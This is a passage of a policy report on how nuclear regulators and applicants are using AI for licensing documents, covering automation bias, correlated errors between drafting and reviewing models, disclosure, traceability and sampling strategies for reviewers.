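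The timing of the classification also matters. In its 2014 question about the heat exchanger, the NRC only asked Duke to reconcile two sentences, but by 2016 the agency had recorded changes to the condensate return. Someone classifying the question afterward might call it blocking, but an agent would have to classify it on the day it arrived.

A high accuracy rate would not be enough to show that an agent can sort exchanges reliably. Suppose 60 of 1,200 exchanges are blocking and the rest are routine. An agent that labels them all routine is right 95 percent of the time but useless. An agent that is 95 percent accurate on each kind sends specialists 57 of the blocking exchanges and 57 routine ones. This cuts the specialists' load from 1,200 exchanges to 114, but it leaves three blocking ones among the 1,086 that agents settle. If the NRC checked a random 100 of those 1,086, it would have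 about a one in four chance of finding any of the three.

Applicants could lose something too, because their engineers may not have to think about questions that an agent answers from the files. The proposal looks safest for exchanges that only involve requesting a missing document or confirming a figure, which may be a large share of the 95 percent.

### Can a model review a safety argument?

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone at the NRC or Argonne seems to have. They used cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which represents a safety argument as a tree, with claims in rectangles, reasoning in parallelograms and evidence in circles. They turned established criteria for reviewing such cases into formal rules covering what to check, what can be wrong and how to fix it. They built these rules into prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

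The cases came from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Yu and colleagues measured the coherence, usefulness and informativeness of each model's reviews, and sorted the strengths and faults by topic. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most models reviewed the cases fairly well, but they sometimes hallucinated or made comments too general to help the people fixing the case. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

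Much stronger models have replaced all four, so that conclusion may be out of date. The choice of measures is a more lasting problem. A review can score well on coherence, usefulness and informativeness by discussing seven faults, yet miss the eighth. Regulators need to know what share of faults the reviews detect, which none of the three measures shows.

Yu and colleagues also describe Tim Kelly's four-stage method for human reviewers, who identify the argument, check its form, check that it is expressed fully enough to be judged, and finally try to defeat it. AI should help a great deal with the first two stages. But the argument in the cooling tank case has perfect form, because it supports a claim about condensate return with a laboratory test of condensate return. Someone would find the mistake only at the fourth stage, by comparing the test with the wall.

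A current model could probably make that comparison if it had both documents. But the laboratory report may be in the applicant's files, where NRC staff see it only if they ask for it in an audit. SimplifAI answers from NRC documents, so a specialist would first have to suspect that the report was worth requesting.

### What happens when the tool is wrong

An AI tool that misses some errors can still be useful if the human reviewer catches them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, makes reviewers less likely to do so. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) applies research on this bias to nuclear regulation and treats whether anyone will catch an AI error as the important question. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, and wants regulators to adopt AI with better safeguards.

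The research distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the tool lists 12 concerns about the cooling system, and the specialist checks all 12 but doesn't think about the plate. In an error of commission, people follow the tool's wrong answer despite evidence against it. For example, the specialist doubts the 90 percent figure but drops the matter when the tool reports that the figure meets the criteria.

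Stein's main evidence is a randomized trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians in 13 states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause, first alone and then with an AI model's opinion. The researchers had made the model systematically biased in some of the cases.

| AI's opinion | Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points |
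|---|---|
| Accurate, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the explanations did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. They highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that the model relied on, which gives a clinician little to check. A reference to a numbered section of a design document should work better because a reviewer can open the section and check it, though they have to take the time to do so.

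Such a tool could still do more good than harm. Without explanations, the gains and losses in average accuracy would cancel out if the AI were biased in about 20 percent of cases (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). If it were biased in one case out of ten, it would still raise average accuracy by about 1.5 points. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but a nuclear regulator has more reason to worry about the one case in ten, because the same weakness in the tool could affect the same subject in every application.

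Other studies that Stein cites also found automation bias. Trainee doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57 to 48 percent when researchers gave them deliberately wrong computer readings. In a flight simulator, pilots shut down an engine after a false automated alert, even though they had said beforehand that they would not. Experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices but are not immune.

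Most of this research covers decisions that people make in seconds or minutes. NRC reviewers have months, several layers of colleagues and a duty to write down their reasons, and Stein counts all of these as real protection. But after two years of mostly correct AI output, reviewers may start to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. They may also lose the skill to do the work unaided, or assume that somebody else has checked. In one experiment, teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

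Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is scarce because the tools are new. The NRC may be more exposed than most agencies, since many of its senior experts have left and their replacements will learn the job with SimplifAI at hand. The tool can show a new engineer what the agency asked in 2014, but is less likely to teach them how reviewers arrived at those questions.

### Is licensing more like mammography?

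AI has improved some expert reviews. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without AI. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, though this difference could be due to chance. Similar improvements could help a regulator with too few reviewers.

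The results of the two trials are compatible, and the same tool could produce both. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians bad advice to see how they would respond, while the Swedish trial measured the overall effect of a good tool that made its usual number of mistakes.

The Swedish radiologists used AI software to score each scan for risk. The clinic sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, so a radiologist still looked at every scan. The AI mainly changed how much attention each scan received, which is also the purpose of the NRC's three bins.

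Unlike the NRC, doctors can check whether the scores are reliable. Developers can train the software on huge numbers of scans from women whose later health they know, and a cancer that a radiologist misses usually becomes apparent within a few years. The NRC reviews only a handful of new reactors a year and has no list of the errors its reviewers missed, so nobody yet knows whether the sections SimplifAI puts in the lowest bin contain fewer errors.

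Only some licensing tasks, therefore, resemble reading mammograms. Checking that an application has all its required parts, or finding every earlier question about condensate, is repetitive, and staff can quickly see whether the tool is right. AI will probably help there much as it helped the radiologists. Judging whether a cooling system is adequate is closer to the clinicians' task, because the reviewer has to combine several kinds of evidence and notice when a confident opinion is wrong. Most of the NRC's current uses are of the first kind, but the technical evaluation templates Nakanishi mentions could gradually become the second kind if the tool begins to fill them in.

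### The same model on both sides

A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the writer, which may not happen when AI both drafts and reviews. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, and so did Microsoft's drafting tool in the Idaho trial. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Everstar's Gordian runs on Microsoft's Azure platform, which offers OpenAI's models among others. Models from one family share much of their training text and methods, so a passage that misleads the drafting model may well mislead the reviewing model too.

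Gordian's trouble with safety limits and operating ranges, which Nuclear News reported, is a good example. Suppose a draft lists 200 parameters and gives ten of them the wrong role. A reviewing model that makes this mistake equally often, but independently, would have a 5 percent chance of misreading each parameter, so it would flag nine or ten of the errors. A closely related model might misread eight of the same ten and flag only two. The human reviewer would then see fewer discrepancies and could easily conclude that the draft was better than it was.

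The Idaho trial may be an example of this problem. The agent that reviewed the draft was a copy of the model that wrote it, and the finished chapter still contained the boric acid error. However, the software sometimes cut the agents off, which could also explain why the error remained.

Different models can still miss the same error if they rely on the same documents. If an approved safety evaluation in the NRC's library contains the 90 percent figure, the drafting tool can cite that evaluation as a source and the reviewing tool can accept it as a precedent.

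Applicants may also unintentionally tailor their documents to the reviewing tool. Slides on the NRC's website describe an industry pilot of an AI "Document Compliance Check", which identifies the requirements for an application and assesses how well a document addresses each one. Applicants will revise until the check finds no problems, which should remove many real omissions before the regulator spends any time on them. But if the NRC then runs a similar check, a clean result will mostly show that the applicant had already used one. The Idaho laboratory is working on AI for both the "Generation and Review" of documented safety analyses for DOE's own facilities, and an Idaho talk at the NRC's March 2026 symposium covered this work.

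Regulators can reduce the overlap. They could choose a model from a different company, give it the test reports and drawings instead of only the finished chapters, and ask it how the tank could run dry instead of whether the chapter meets the requirements. The last two steps would probably help even with the same model. An independent calculation of the tank's water loss would not depend on how a language model reads the text, though someone would still need to question the 90 percent figure.

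### Stein's five controls

The NRC already expects reactor designers to justify what they automate and to show that operators can take over when the automation fails. Stein wants the agency to apply the same discipline to its own reviews and recommends five controls. The controls draw on research from other fields, and nobody has tested them in nuclear licensing.

The most important step is for the reviewer to make a first judgment before seeing the AI's output. A cooling specialist who reads the tank chapter alone might write down "ask about the test plate". That note remains even if the tool then lists 12 other concerns. This takes time, so Stein would require it only for conclusions that are significant to safety. If AI halves the hours for most of a review but reviewers still spend the full time on the most significant fifth, total hours fall by 40 percent instead of 50. The main weakness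 is that someone or something must first decide which conclusions are significant. If SimplifAI has already rated the cooling tank as low in significance, nobody will make the independent judgment, so people should do that part of the sorting themselves.

Stein also wants tools to state their uncertainty, assumptions and limits prominently. If a tool reported only that the tank "meets the 72-hour requirement", the specialist would learn very little. If it added "provided at least 75 percent of the steam returns", the specialist would know to check the laboratory report. The 75 percent figure is more useful than a general statement that the model is fairly confident because it comes from a calculation.

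The third control is traceability. Each AI finding should link to the regulation, document or factual claim behind it. These links make each finding easier to check. They also let the agency compare many reviews and notice if the tool keeps misreading the same standard, a pattern that a reviewer working on a single application cannot see.

The fourth is regular practice without AI. Staff would do selected reviews by hand to keep their skills, much as pilots train for autopilot failures. These reviews would count toward real applications, so the agency would lose only the time that AI would have saved. It would also have to keep the older search tools and procedures usable.

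The fifth combines personal responsibility with monitoring. Stein wants a named person to answer for each judgment, because experiments found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure did not protect them in the same way. The agency would also track how often reviewers accept the AI's recommendations and how thoroughly they check them. A rising acceptance rate could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Stein warns that none of this will work if schedule pressure penalizes reviewers for disagreeing with the tool. The NRC's deadlines create this kind of pressure.

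Blind tests with planted errors, which Stein includes in the monitoring, can resolve the ambiguity. Someone inserts known mistakes into a copy of an application, and the agency counts how many the reviewers find. This would give a detection rate, which nobody in nuclear licensing seems to have.

Planting errors would also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain after review. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors and 35 real ones, they are catching about 70 percent, so the application had about 50 real errors and about 15 are still in it. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A wrong leak limit takes a minute to plant, but an error like the condensate return requires an engineer to invent a false assumption and carry it consistently through several documents. Tests that use only the easy kind will overstate how well reviewers do.

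Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent, the NRC would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it. That is too many for one application, but it could spread them over dozens of amendment reviews. It could also give SimplifAI to only half of the test reviewers, which would show whether the tool helps people find errors or only finish sooner.

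## What can a regulator require before it accepts an application?

If an applicant corrects an error before filing, the regulator spends no time reviewing it. Regulators can push applicants to find and correct more errors themselves through legal duties, fees, rules about what an application contains, and limits on how much anyone may submit. Several of the existing rules were written when a long technical document took months to write, and they work less well when one takes a day.

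### Is the duty to be accurate enough?

The broadest American rule is section 50.9 of the NRC's nuclear regulations, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, which requires whatever an applicant gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An applicant that finds information with significant implications for public safety must notify the NRC within two working days.

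A company can break this rule without meaning to. In 1978, a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against a Virginia utility that had not told regulators about signs of a geological fault at its North Anna site. The court agreed with the NRC that leaving out important facts can count as a false statement, even if the company did not know it was making one. Section 50.9, added in 1987, does not mention intent. An applicant therefore can't excuse a wrong leak limit by blaming the drafting tool.

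The rule's weakness is that enforcement starts only when someone finds an error. Suppose thorough checking would cost an applicant $1 million, a serious error would bring a $2 million penalty, and regulators have a 10 percent chance of finding it. The expected penalty for an error is $200,000, so the fine alone does not make checking worthwhile. Delay is probably a stronger incentive. A company that has borrowed $1 billion at 8 percent pays about $6.7 million in interest for each month of delay. But fixed deadlines weaken this incentive if applicants expect a decision on time no matter how many questions their documents raise.

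An officer of the company also has to sign the application under oath. The oath addresses deliberate lying, which is not the main danger of AI drafting. It may even discourage the officer from reading closely, since prosecutors would struggle to show that someone knowingly swore to a false paragraph they hadn't read. The NRC's new advanced reactor rules have a similar gap. Under one provision, the NRC can take action against individual suppliers and consultants, as well as applicants, for deliberate misconduct. That provision probably wouldn't apply to a software company that didn't know its tool had invented a leak limit.

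Quality assurance rules do more to prevent honest mistakes. For equipment that matters to safety, someone other than the original designer has to check the design, and the company has to keep records of the check. This still works if a qualified person works through the calculation. However, it takes time from the same engineers who wanted to save time by using AI. Nuclear News reports that DOE eventually wants to use the same kind of software to produce quality assurance documents, which could include the record of the check. A completed checklist would then be weak evidence that anyone had done the check. An inspector would learn more by asking the checker to explain one of the calculations.

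### Turning weak applications away

The NRC charges applicants by the hour for review, so a company whose unclear filing adds 1,000 hours of work can receive a six-figure bill for them. This is an advantage over institutions that read submissions for free. But the fee is small compared with the cost of a reactor, it stops at the cap, and the NRC can't quickly use the money to hire another specialist in condensation. Other applicants wait longer for that specialist and get no compensation. Higher fees would also be hardest on small companies with good designs, which is one reason developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate.

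The NRC lists three possible results of an acceptance review for small non-power reactors. The staff can accept a request, find it unacceptable but let the applicant supplement it, or find it unacceptable without that chance. The last result sets the applicant back the most. The NRC's *Checklist for Performing Acceptance Reviews for Non-Power Reactor License Amendment Requests* (2017) is meant to help staff spot missing technical information.

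AI drafting is especially likely to hide a missing analysis, because a tool can produce several orderly pages where Oklo's application had obvious gaps. In a hypothetical example, twenty companies apply and six have skipped an essential analysis. The acceptance review would stop five of those six if the applications were drafted without AI, but only one if they were drafted with it. Specialists would then spend 5,000 hours on the detailed review of each of the four additional weak applications before discovering the gap, for a total of 20,000 hours lost.

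The regulator could prevent much of this by spending an extra 200 hours on each application at the start, enough to check whether the main calculations exist. This would take 4,000 hours for 20 applications, but it would save 15,000 hours if it stopped three of those four.

*Effectiveness Review of LIC-109 for Acceptance Reviews* (Bloom, 2015) describes an NRC project to find out whether acceptance reviews were adding efficiency and to "modify or eliminate" the process if not. AI drafting strengthens the case for modifying it. Applicants can now put text under every heading with little effort, so checking for missing sections achieves less than it did, and checking the substance achieves more. But the NRC's review schedule starts when it dockets an application, so a longer check before docketing would draw complaints that the agency is hiding delay. A deeper check could also lead staff to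 reject sound applications for unusual reactors because the analyses differ from what they expect.

The NRC already restricts the use of borrowed evidence. It generally does not let a plant owner cite a topical report in a license amendment request until its staff have approved the report. This closes a loophole from the 1970s, when applicants could cite reports that nobody at the agency had assessed. The owner also has to explain any relevant difference between its plant and the one the report assumes, and the NRC gives the example of a different type of main feed pump. For the cooling tank, the owner would have to compare the laboratory's plate with the real wall, but a tool can easily write "There are no relevant differences" when nobody has made that comparison.

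### What regulators say about AI-written applications

The American and British regulators and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) have published one joint paper on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). It mainly concerns AI that helps run or maintain a plant, and according to its disclaimer, it should not be taken as requirements or guidance.

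The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently they act. Drafting tools seem to belong in the same group as AI that helps engineers design safety systems. People have time to check the output before anyone relies on it, but an unnoticed error could have serious effects, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying "any outputs". They also warn that the same AI failure could affect several reactors at once, and that people may stop checking a system that usually works. These are the right concerns, but the paper does not say whether applicants should label an AI-written chapter.

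ONR has since answered that question in a new guide for its inspectors, which says that a safety case should be transparent about where and how the company used AI. It lists drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis as examples of significant uses. The company also has to oversee the work closely enough to be sure that the material suits its purpose. This is guidance rather than law, and it does not specify how much checking is enough. ONR's other recent work on AI is about different uses. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project with several nuclear companies on two systems that interpret images.

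The NRC does not appear to have an equivalent rule. Its internal AI policy does not cover AI use by anyone outside the agency (NRC, 2025). The agency has also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they are adequate for AI use in the industry. The NRC says the resulting report, published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. That position is defensible because section 50.9 applies to every sentence, whoever or whatever wrote it. But reviewers cannot assume that a company will tell them about AI use unless they ask.

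In April 2026, DOE's team told Nuclear News that it was pursuing a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. The group may exist by now, but the NRC's page on AI in the nuclear industry did not list it when the agency last reviewed the page on November 5. The page listed joint projects with other countries, research and public workshops. The NRC held a workshop on September 15 on regulatory questions about AI across the industry. In Britain, the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, has also called for a joint group of companies and regulators, and for guidance on using generative AI in safety cases.

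Canada has no obvious rule on AI-written applications either. But under the CNSC's *REGDOC-1.1.3*, a guide for companies that want to operate a nuclear power plant, the safety measures described in an application become part of the basis for the license once the Commission grants it. If a drafting tool adds a plausible secondary control center that nobody planned to build, the company has committed to having one. This gives applicants a good reason to delete generic text and takes the regulator almost no effort, but it works only if somebody later compares the plant with the application.

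### What would disclosure tell a reviewer?

A bare statement that a company used AI is nearly useless. For example, when ONR published a draft of its revised safety principles for comment in July, it said it had used AI, with human oversight, "to enhance the drafting process" (ONR, 2026). ONR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't tell which principles the AI worked on, whether it changed their meaning or what the overseers checked. As AI becomes part of ordinary office software, every applicant will be able to make the same statement about every chapter.

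A more useful disclosure would state, for each section, whether AI found the sources, wrote the text, built the argument or did the analysis, which tool and version the applicant used, and who checked the result. If reviewers then discovered that one version of a tool confused safety limits with operating ranges, they could find every application that used it.

*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a blog post about the Everstar demonstration, makes a similar argument. It cites DOE's plan for an AI agent to check that AI-written documents are ready to submit, and predicts that NRC reviewers will ask which model wrote a section, whether anyone has changed the tool's settings since, and whether they can verify the checking agent's work. It also proposes that companies account for AI agents as they do for nuclear material, recording each time an agent starts,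 splits or merges with another. That seems excessive for a drafting tool, because a reviewer needs the design document to check a leak limit, and records of the origins of the agent that copied the limit will not help.

Disclosing AI use takes little effort, but the requirement depends on applicants' honesty. If regulators examine AI-written sections more strictly, applicants have a reason not to disclose them, and AI-text detectors are too unreliable to prove a violation. In 2025 the maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, began to require anyone who reported a security flaw to say whether they had used AI. Worthless AI-written reports kept coming, and within a year the project had taken stronger action.

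### A source for every number

Traceability rules address errors that disclosure does not. The regulator could require each number in an application to link to the page of the calculation, test or design record that supports it. An invented leak limit would then have no link, or would link to a page with a different number.

Such a rule is practical, since Everstar's document and the best section in the Idaho comparison both cited their sources. Nobody has yet shown how many errors the rule prevents.

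Most of the work is in checking the links. At five statements a page and five minutes a statement, the rate assumed earlier for Everstar's document, an applicant would need 5,000 hours to check a 12,000-page application, or about three engineers working for a year. That is a lot for a startup, but it is a twelfth of the 60,000 hours the NRC might spend on the review. Owners of old plants could have more trouble, because some of their original records may exist only on paper or not at all. A sound plant could fail this test, so the rule would need to let owners justify a number with new analysis.

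Before accepting an application, regulators could test compliance by picking 20 numbers at random and asking the applicant to produce the source of each within a day. If one number in ten lacks a proper source, the chance of picking at least one of these is 88 percent. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to 18 percent. The test would expose a careless applicant but usually miss a single invented value.

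A link also does nothing for a correct copy of a bad input. Structured data can help with that. Instead of leaving an important assumption in the middle of a paragraph, the applicant would enter it in a standard form, such as this one for the cooling tank:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of steam that returns to the tank as water |
| Value used | 90 percent |
| Role | Assumption in the 72-hour cooling claim |
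| Lowest value at which the claim holds | 75 percent |
| Source | Laboratory condensation test |
| Surface in the test | Smooth steel plate |
| Surface in the plant | Steel wall with welds and brackets |

Anyone who reads the form can see the problem in the last two rows. In its guide, ONR already expects safety cases to identify key assumptions, the basis for them and how sensitive the conclusions are to them. A standard form would also let software find every application that relies on the same test, and would keep safety limits separate from operating ranges.

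The form will be weakest where its designers did not foresee a problem. They might not think to include a field for the test surface, for example, and developers of unusual reactors could find that their most important assumptions fit none of the fields. An applicant could also let AI write "representative of plant conditions" in both rows. But an inspector could disprove that specific statement by looking at the wall, whereas a well-written paragraph might never mention surfaces.

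### A named engineer for each section

A regulator could require each section to carry the name of a person who has checked it and can answer questions about it. One officer can't vouch for 12,000 pages from personal knowledge, but an engineer could vouch for one chapter. The American code for reactor vessels and piping already requires registered professional engineers to certify certain design documents. This requirement addresses the worst outcome of AI drafting, which is an argument that nobody at the company has worked through.

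American federal courts have tested a version of this rule, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. Lawyers throughout the profession knew about the case within days, but it did not stop the problem. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed about 120 decisions on material invented by AI in May 2025 and more than 600 by the end of that year.

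Sanctions may have had some effect despite those numbers. AI use was growing quickly, opponents had learned to look for invented cases, and many of the filings came from people without lawyers, who have no professional license to lose. Nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations because they feared a fine. But in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not enough and removed three lawyers from a case, including two who had not checked citations that a colleague took from ChatGPT.

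Nuclear regulators would find it harder than courts do to hold people responsible for the accuracy of what they sign. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a cited court case does not exist, and the opposing lawyer is paid to check. Most reactor applications have no opposing party, and a bad assumption about condensation may take weeks to find.

The regulator can question the named engineer before accepting the application. Without giving notice of the questions, staff could ask why the tank would last 72 hours and what would make it fail. Someone who had only approved a draft would struggle with the second question. Interviewing 50 engineers for perhaps two hours each would take 100 hours of scarce specialist time. The interviews could also be unfair to good engineers who explain themselves badly in meetings, so a poor interview should lead to more questions rather than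 an automatic rejection. Companies could evade the rule by hiring people to sign, but those people would not do well in the interview.

### Limits on length and number

Some institutions have responded to AI by accepting less. The table describes three of them.

| Institution | What was happening | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research | Some researchers submitted more than 40 applications in one round | Since September 2025, each researcher may submit six a year |
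| arXiv, a website for research papers | Hundreds of computer science review articles arrived each month, most of them little more than lists of other papers | Since October 2025, reviews and opinion papers in that field need peer review first |
| curl | The share of security reports that described a real flaw fell from over 15 percent to under 5 percent | Since the end of January 2026, it has paid no rewards for reports |

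There is little evidence of what happened after the NIH introduced the cap. The agency said when it announced the cap that relatively few researchers averaged more than six applications a year, so the rule probably doesn't affect most of them. Any effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happened at the agency, including a long government shutdown that began days after the cap took effect.

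Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send in badly researched ones. By the spring of 2026, he was saying that the worthless reports had mostly stopped. Good ones had replaced them, nearly all found with the help of AI, and there were so many that they took up hours of his day. Ending the payments may have discouraged the worst reporters, but better AI models probably explain much of the change. If drafting tools improve, a regulator could likewise find that its filters against bad applications matter less and that its staff still have more applications than they can read.

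All three limits also shut out good work. An NIH researcher with seven strong ideas has to hold one back, a newcomer's excellent survey may wait months for a journal, and some skilled people won't look for flaws in curl without pay. These institutions can tolerate such losses because another researcher may pursue the idea or another website may publish it. But a nuclear plant operator who needs a license change can't apply anywhere else.

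A cap per company would do little to limit applications for new reactors, since a single company rarely files more than a few. Requests to amend existing licenses are more common. Plants submitted 358 in nine months, a rate of about five a year for each of the 94 operating reactors. A limit of six a year per reactor would therefore affect only the busier plants, but it would have to exempt requests that correct safety problems. Owners would soon describe other requests as safety improvements, or combine three changes in one document that takes as long to review as three separate requests.

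A limit on how many requests a company may have open at once seems better. The company would have to choose which requests matter most, and it could file another as soon as the NRC finished one. Owners of many reactors would need a higher limit than owners of one. The NRC would also need legal authority to refuse a request that was otherwise complete, and it could use that authority to make its backlog look smaller.

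Length limits would address padding, which AI can produce with almost no effort. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) sets no page limit but has a similar aim. The British government accepted a task force's advice to simplify safety cases, and ONR is now trying to return them to their original purpose as practical documents for the people who run the plant. In June, it replaced two of its guides with a new one.

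A promising approach is to limit the length of the main safety argument. The regulator could allow 100 pages to explain why the plant is safe and as many as the applicant needs for calculations and test reports. Writers would then have to decide which hazards matter most, which they can avoid doing in a padded document. They could still hide a weak point in the appendices, so the limit would work best if every major assumption had to appear in the 100 pages. A strict page limit on the whole application would be a mistake, because a complicated reactor needs more analysis than a simple one, and applicants might first cut disclosures such as unexplained scatter in the test results.

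### Should regulators ban AI drafting?

The AI Now Institute wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its reasons include hallucinations, the danger of small errors, and the tendency of AI models to overgeneralize scientific results. In the study it cites on overgeneralization, by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), AI summaries of research were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to draw broader conclusions than the research supported. Treating a test on a smooth plate as evidence about every steel wall would be an error of this kind. But the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may overgeneralize less.

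A ban on AI drafting would be simple to state and would preserve whatever engineers learn from writing. The usual objection, that a ban can't be enforced because AI text is hard to recognize, is weaker in the nuclear industry than elsewhere, because license applicants keep extensive records that inspectors can examine, and employees can report violations. A large utility is unlikely to risk its license to save drafting time. Small contractors far down the supply chain would be harder to police, and companies that obeyed the ban would be at a disadvantage to those that didn't.

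The NIH has tried something close to a ban. It does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's own original ideas, and a researcher found to have broken the rule after winning a grant could lose the grant. The NIH pays for original ideas, so using AI can defeat the purpose of the application. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, needs a company's description of a cooling tank to be true and needs the company to understand it, but the description doesn't have to be original.

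The better argument against a ban is that it would also forbid uses of AI that make applications safer. Everstar's tool, for example, listed gaps in its source documents, and DOE's spokesperson told Nuclear News that such problems might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. DOE has not published a comparison to support this, but it is plausible because people are bad at comparing thousands of numbers across hundreds of documents. The AI Now Institute's proposal covers the whole permitting process, so it would presumably also stop NRC staff from using AI to search for questions the agency asked ten years ago.

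Another problem with a ban is that nobody has measured whether documents written by people are more accurate. People wrote the flawed Nimrod safety case and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill plans that listed walruses. A more reasonable rule would forbid an applicant to rely on a drafting tool until the supplier had published the tool's error rate from an independent test. Idaho National Laboratory once planned to compare an AI draft with the approved safety analysis for DOME, and that comparison would be a good start if testers counted the wrong values and missing systems in the draft. They could also give the same design records to a team of engineers and count the errors in the team's draft.

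## How should reviewers use limited hours?

Some errors will get past the applicant's own checks, and reviewers will have less time to find them. In the earlier example, the cooling system specialist had 100 hours instead of 200. Reading every page twice as fast is probably the worst way to use those hours, because AI-drafted text reads well whether or not it is true. Other methods find more errors per hour, but each tends to miss a particular kind of error.

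### Putting the hours where failure would matter most

In a risk-informed review, reviewers spend most of their time on the systems whose failure would do the most harm. They usually rank the systems with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways an accident could start and develop and gives each a probability. Finan recommends that NRC staff begin each review with a short memo listing which topics need a full review, because they are new or matter most to risk, and which need only a check of what has changed since an earlier approval.

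The applicant builds the risk model and the regulator reviews it. For NuScale's second design, the NRC checked whether the company had used its model to look for weaknesses in the design and in how operators would run the plant. But if the model contains a wrong assumption that makes a system look safe, reviewers who use the model to allocate their hours will spend little time on that system and probably won't find the assumption.

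Suppose the model for the cooling tank plant puts a 72-hour loss of power at once in 10,000 years and assumes the tank fails in one of every 10,000 such events. Tank failure then damages the core once in 100 million years. If the model's total for core damage from all accidents is once in a million years, the tank accounts for 1 percent of the risk, and reviewers give it few hours. But if only 60 percent of the steam returns as water, the tank fails in every such event and damages the core once in 10,000 years, which is 100 times the model's total for the whole plant.

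Reviewers can guard against this by assuming that each system in turn has failed and ranking the systems by how much the total risk rises, a measure that risk analysts call "risk achievement worth". The tank would rank first whatever failure rate the applicant had given it. The extra ranking takes little time once the model exists, but it can't reveal an accident that the model leaves out, like the sequence of small failures at Three Mile Island.

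### Following one claim to the bottom

ONR's inspectors use a method they call "deep thin slice" sampling, in which they examine a narrow subject in great detail. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, advises them to look broadly at the main claims, then take most of their samples where the subject is important, new or uncertain. They may also take a few from less important areas, which gives some protection against a wrong ranking. For the cooling tank, a slice might go like this:

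1. Before reading the chapter, the inspector writes down what it ought to cover, including how the company knows that the water comes back.
2. The inspector finds the claim of 72 hours and the calculation behind it, which depends on a 90 percent return.
3. The inspector asks for the laboratory report that supports the 90 percent and reads how the laboratory ran the test.
4. The inspector compares the laboratory's smooth plate with the drawings of the containment wall or, if the company has built it, with the wall itself.

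The first step takes perhaps an hour and is the best way to catch omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent chapter. Dallas warns against "passive reading" and thinks omissions are often the most serious shortcomings. The slice also crosses specialties, so reviewing it can catch an error that the heat exchanger, structures and testing experts each leave to the others.

When time is short, Dallas tells inspectors to take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply. A specialist who planned five 40-hour samples but now has only 100 hours should do two and spend the remaining 20 hours following up problems. Five 20-hour samples would all stop before reaching the laboratory report. Three or four samples are enough for most plant inspections, and the inspector should normally choose them so that the company cannot offer its best work. Inspectors who find a weakness should take more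 samples and check those for that weakness alone, because it is unlikely to be an isolated case.

Inspectors learn less about the rest of the case from a slice if the company prepared different parts in different ways. An applicant might have its engineers write the cooling chapter and let AI draft the ventilation chapter with hardly any checking. A good result on cooling would then be misleading about the rest of the case. Even if inspectors choose carefully, reviewing only a few slices leaves most of the case unexamined.

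### How much can a random sample find?

Random sampling covers the whole application thinly. Suppose an application contains 5,000 statements that someone can check against a source, and 100 of them, or 2 percent, are wrong. The chance that a random sample includes at least one wrong statement is approximately:

1 − (1 − share of statements that are wrong)^(sample size)

If 2 percent of the 5,000 statements are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one wrong statement. If only five are wrong, the reviewer needs a sample of about 2,250 for the same chance. The table assumes five minutes per statement, as in the earlier examples.

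| Wrong statements among 5,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 12.5 hours |
| 20 | 700 | 58 hours |
| 5 | 2,250 | 188 hours |
| 1 | 4,750 | 396 hours |

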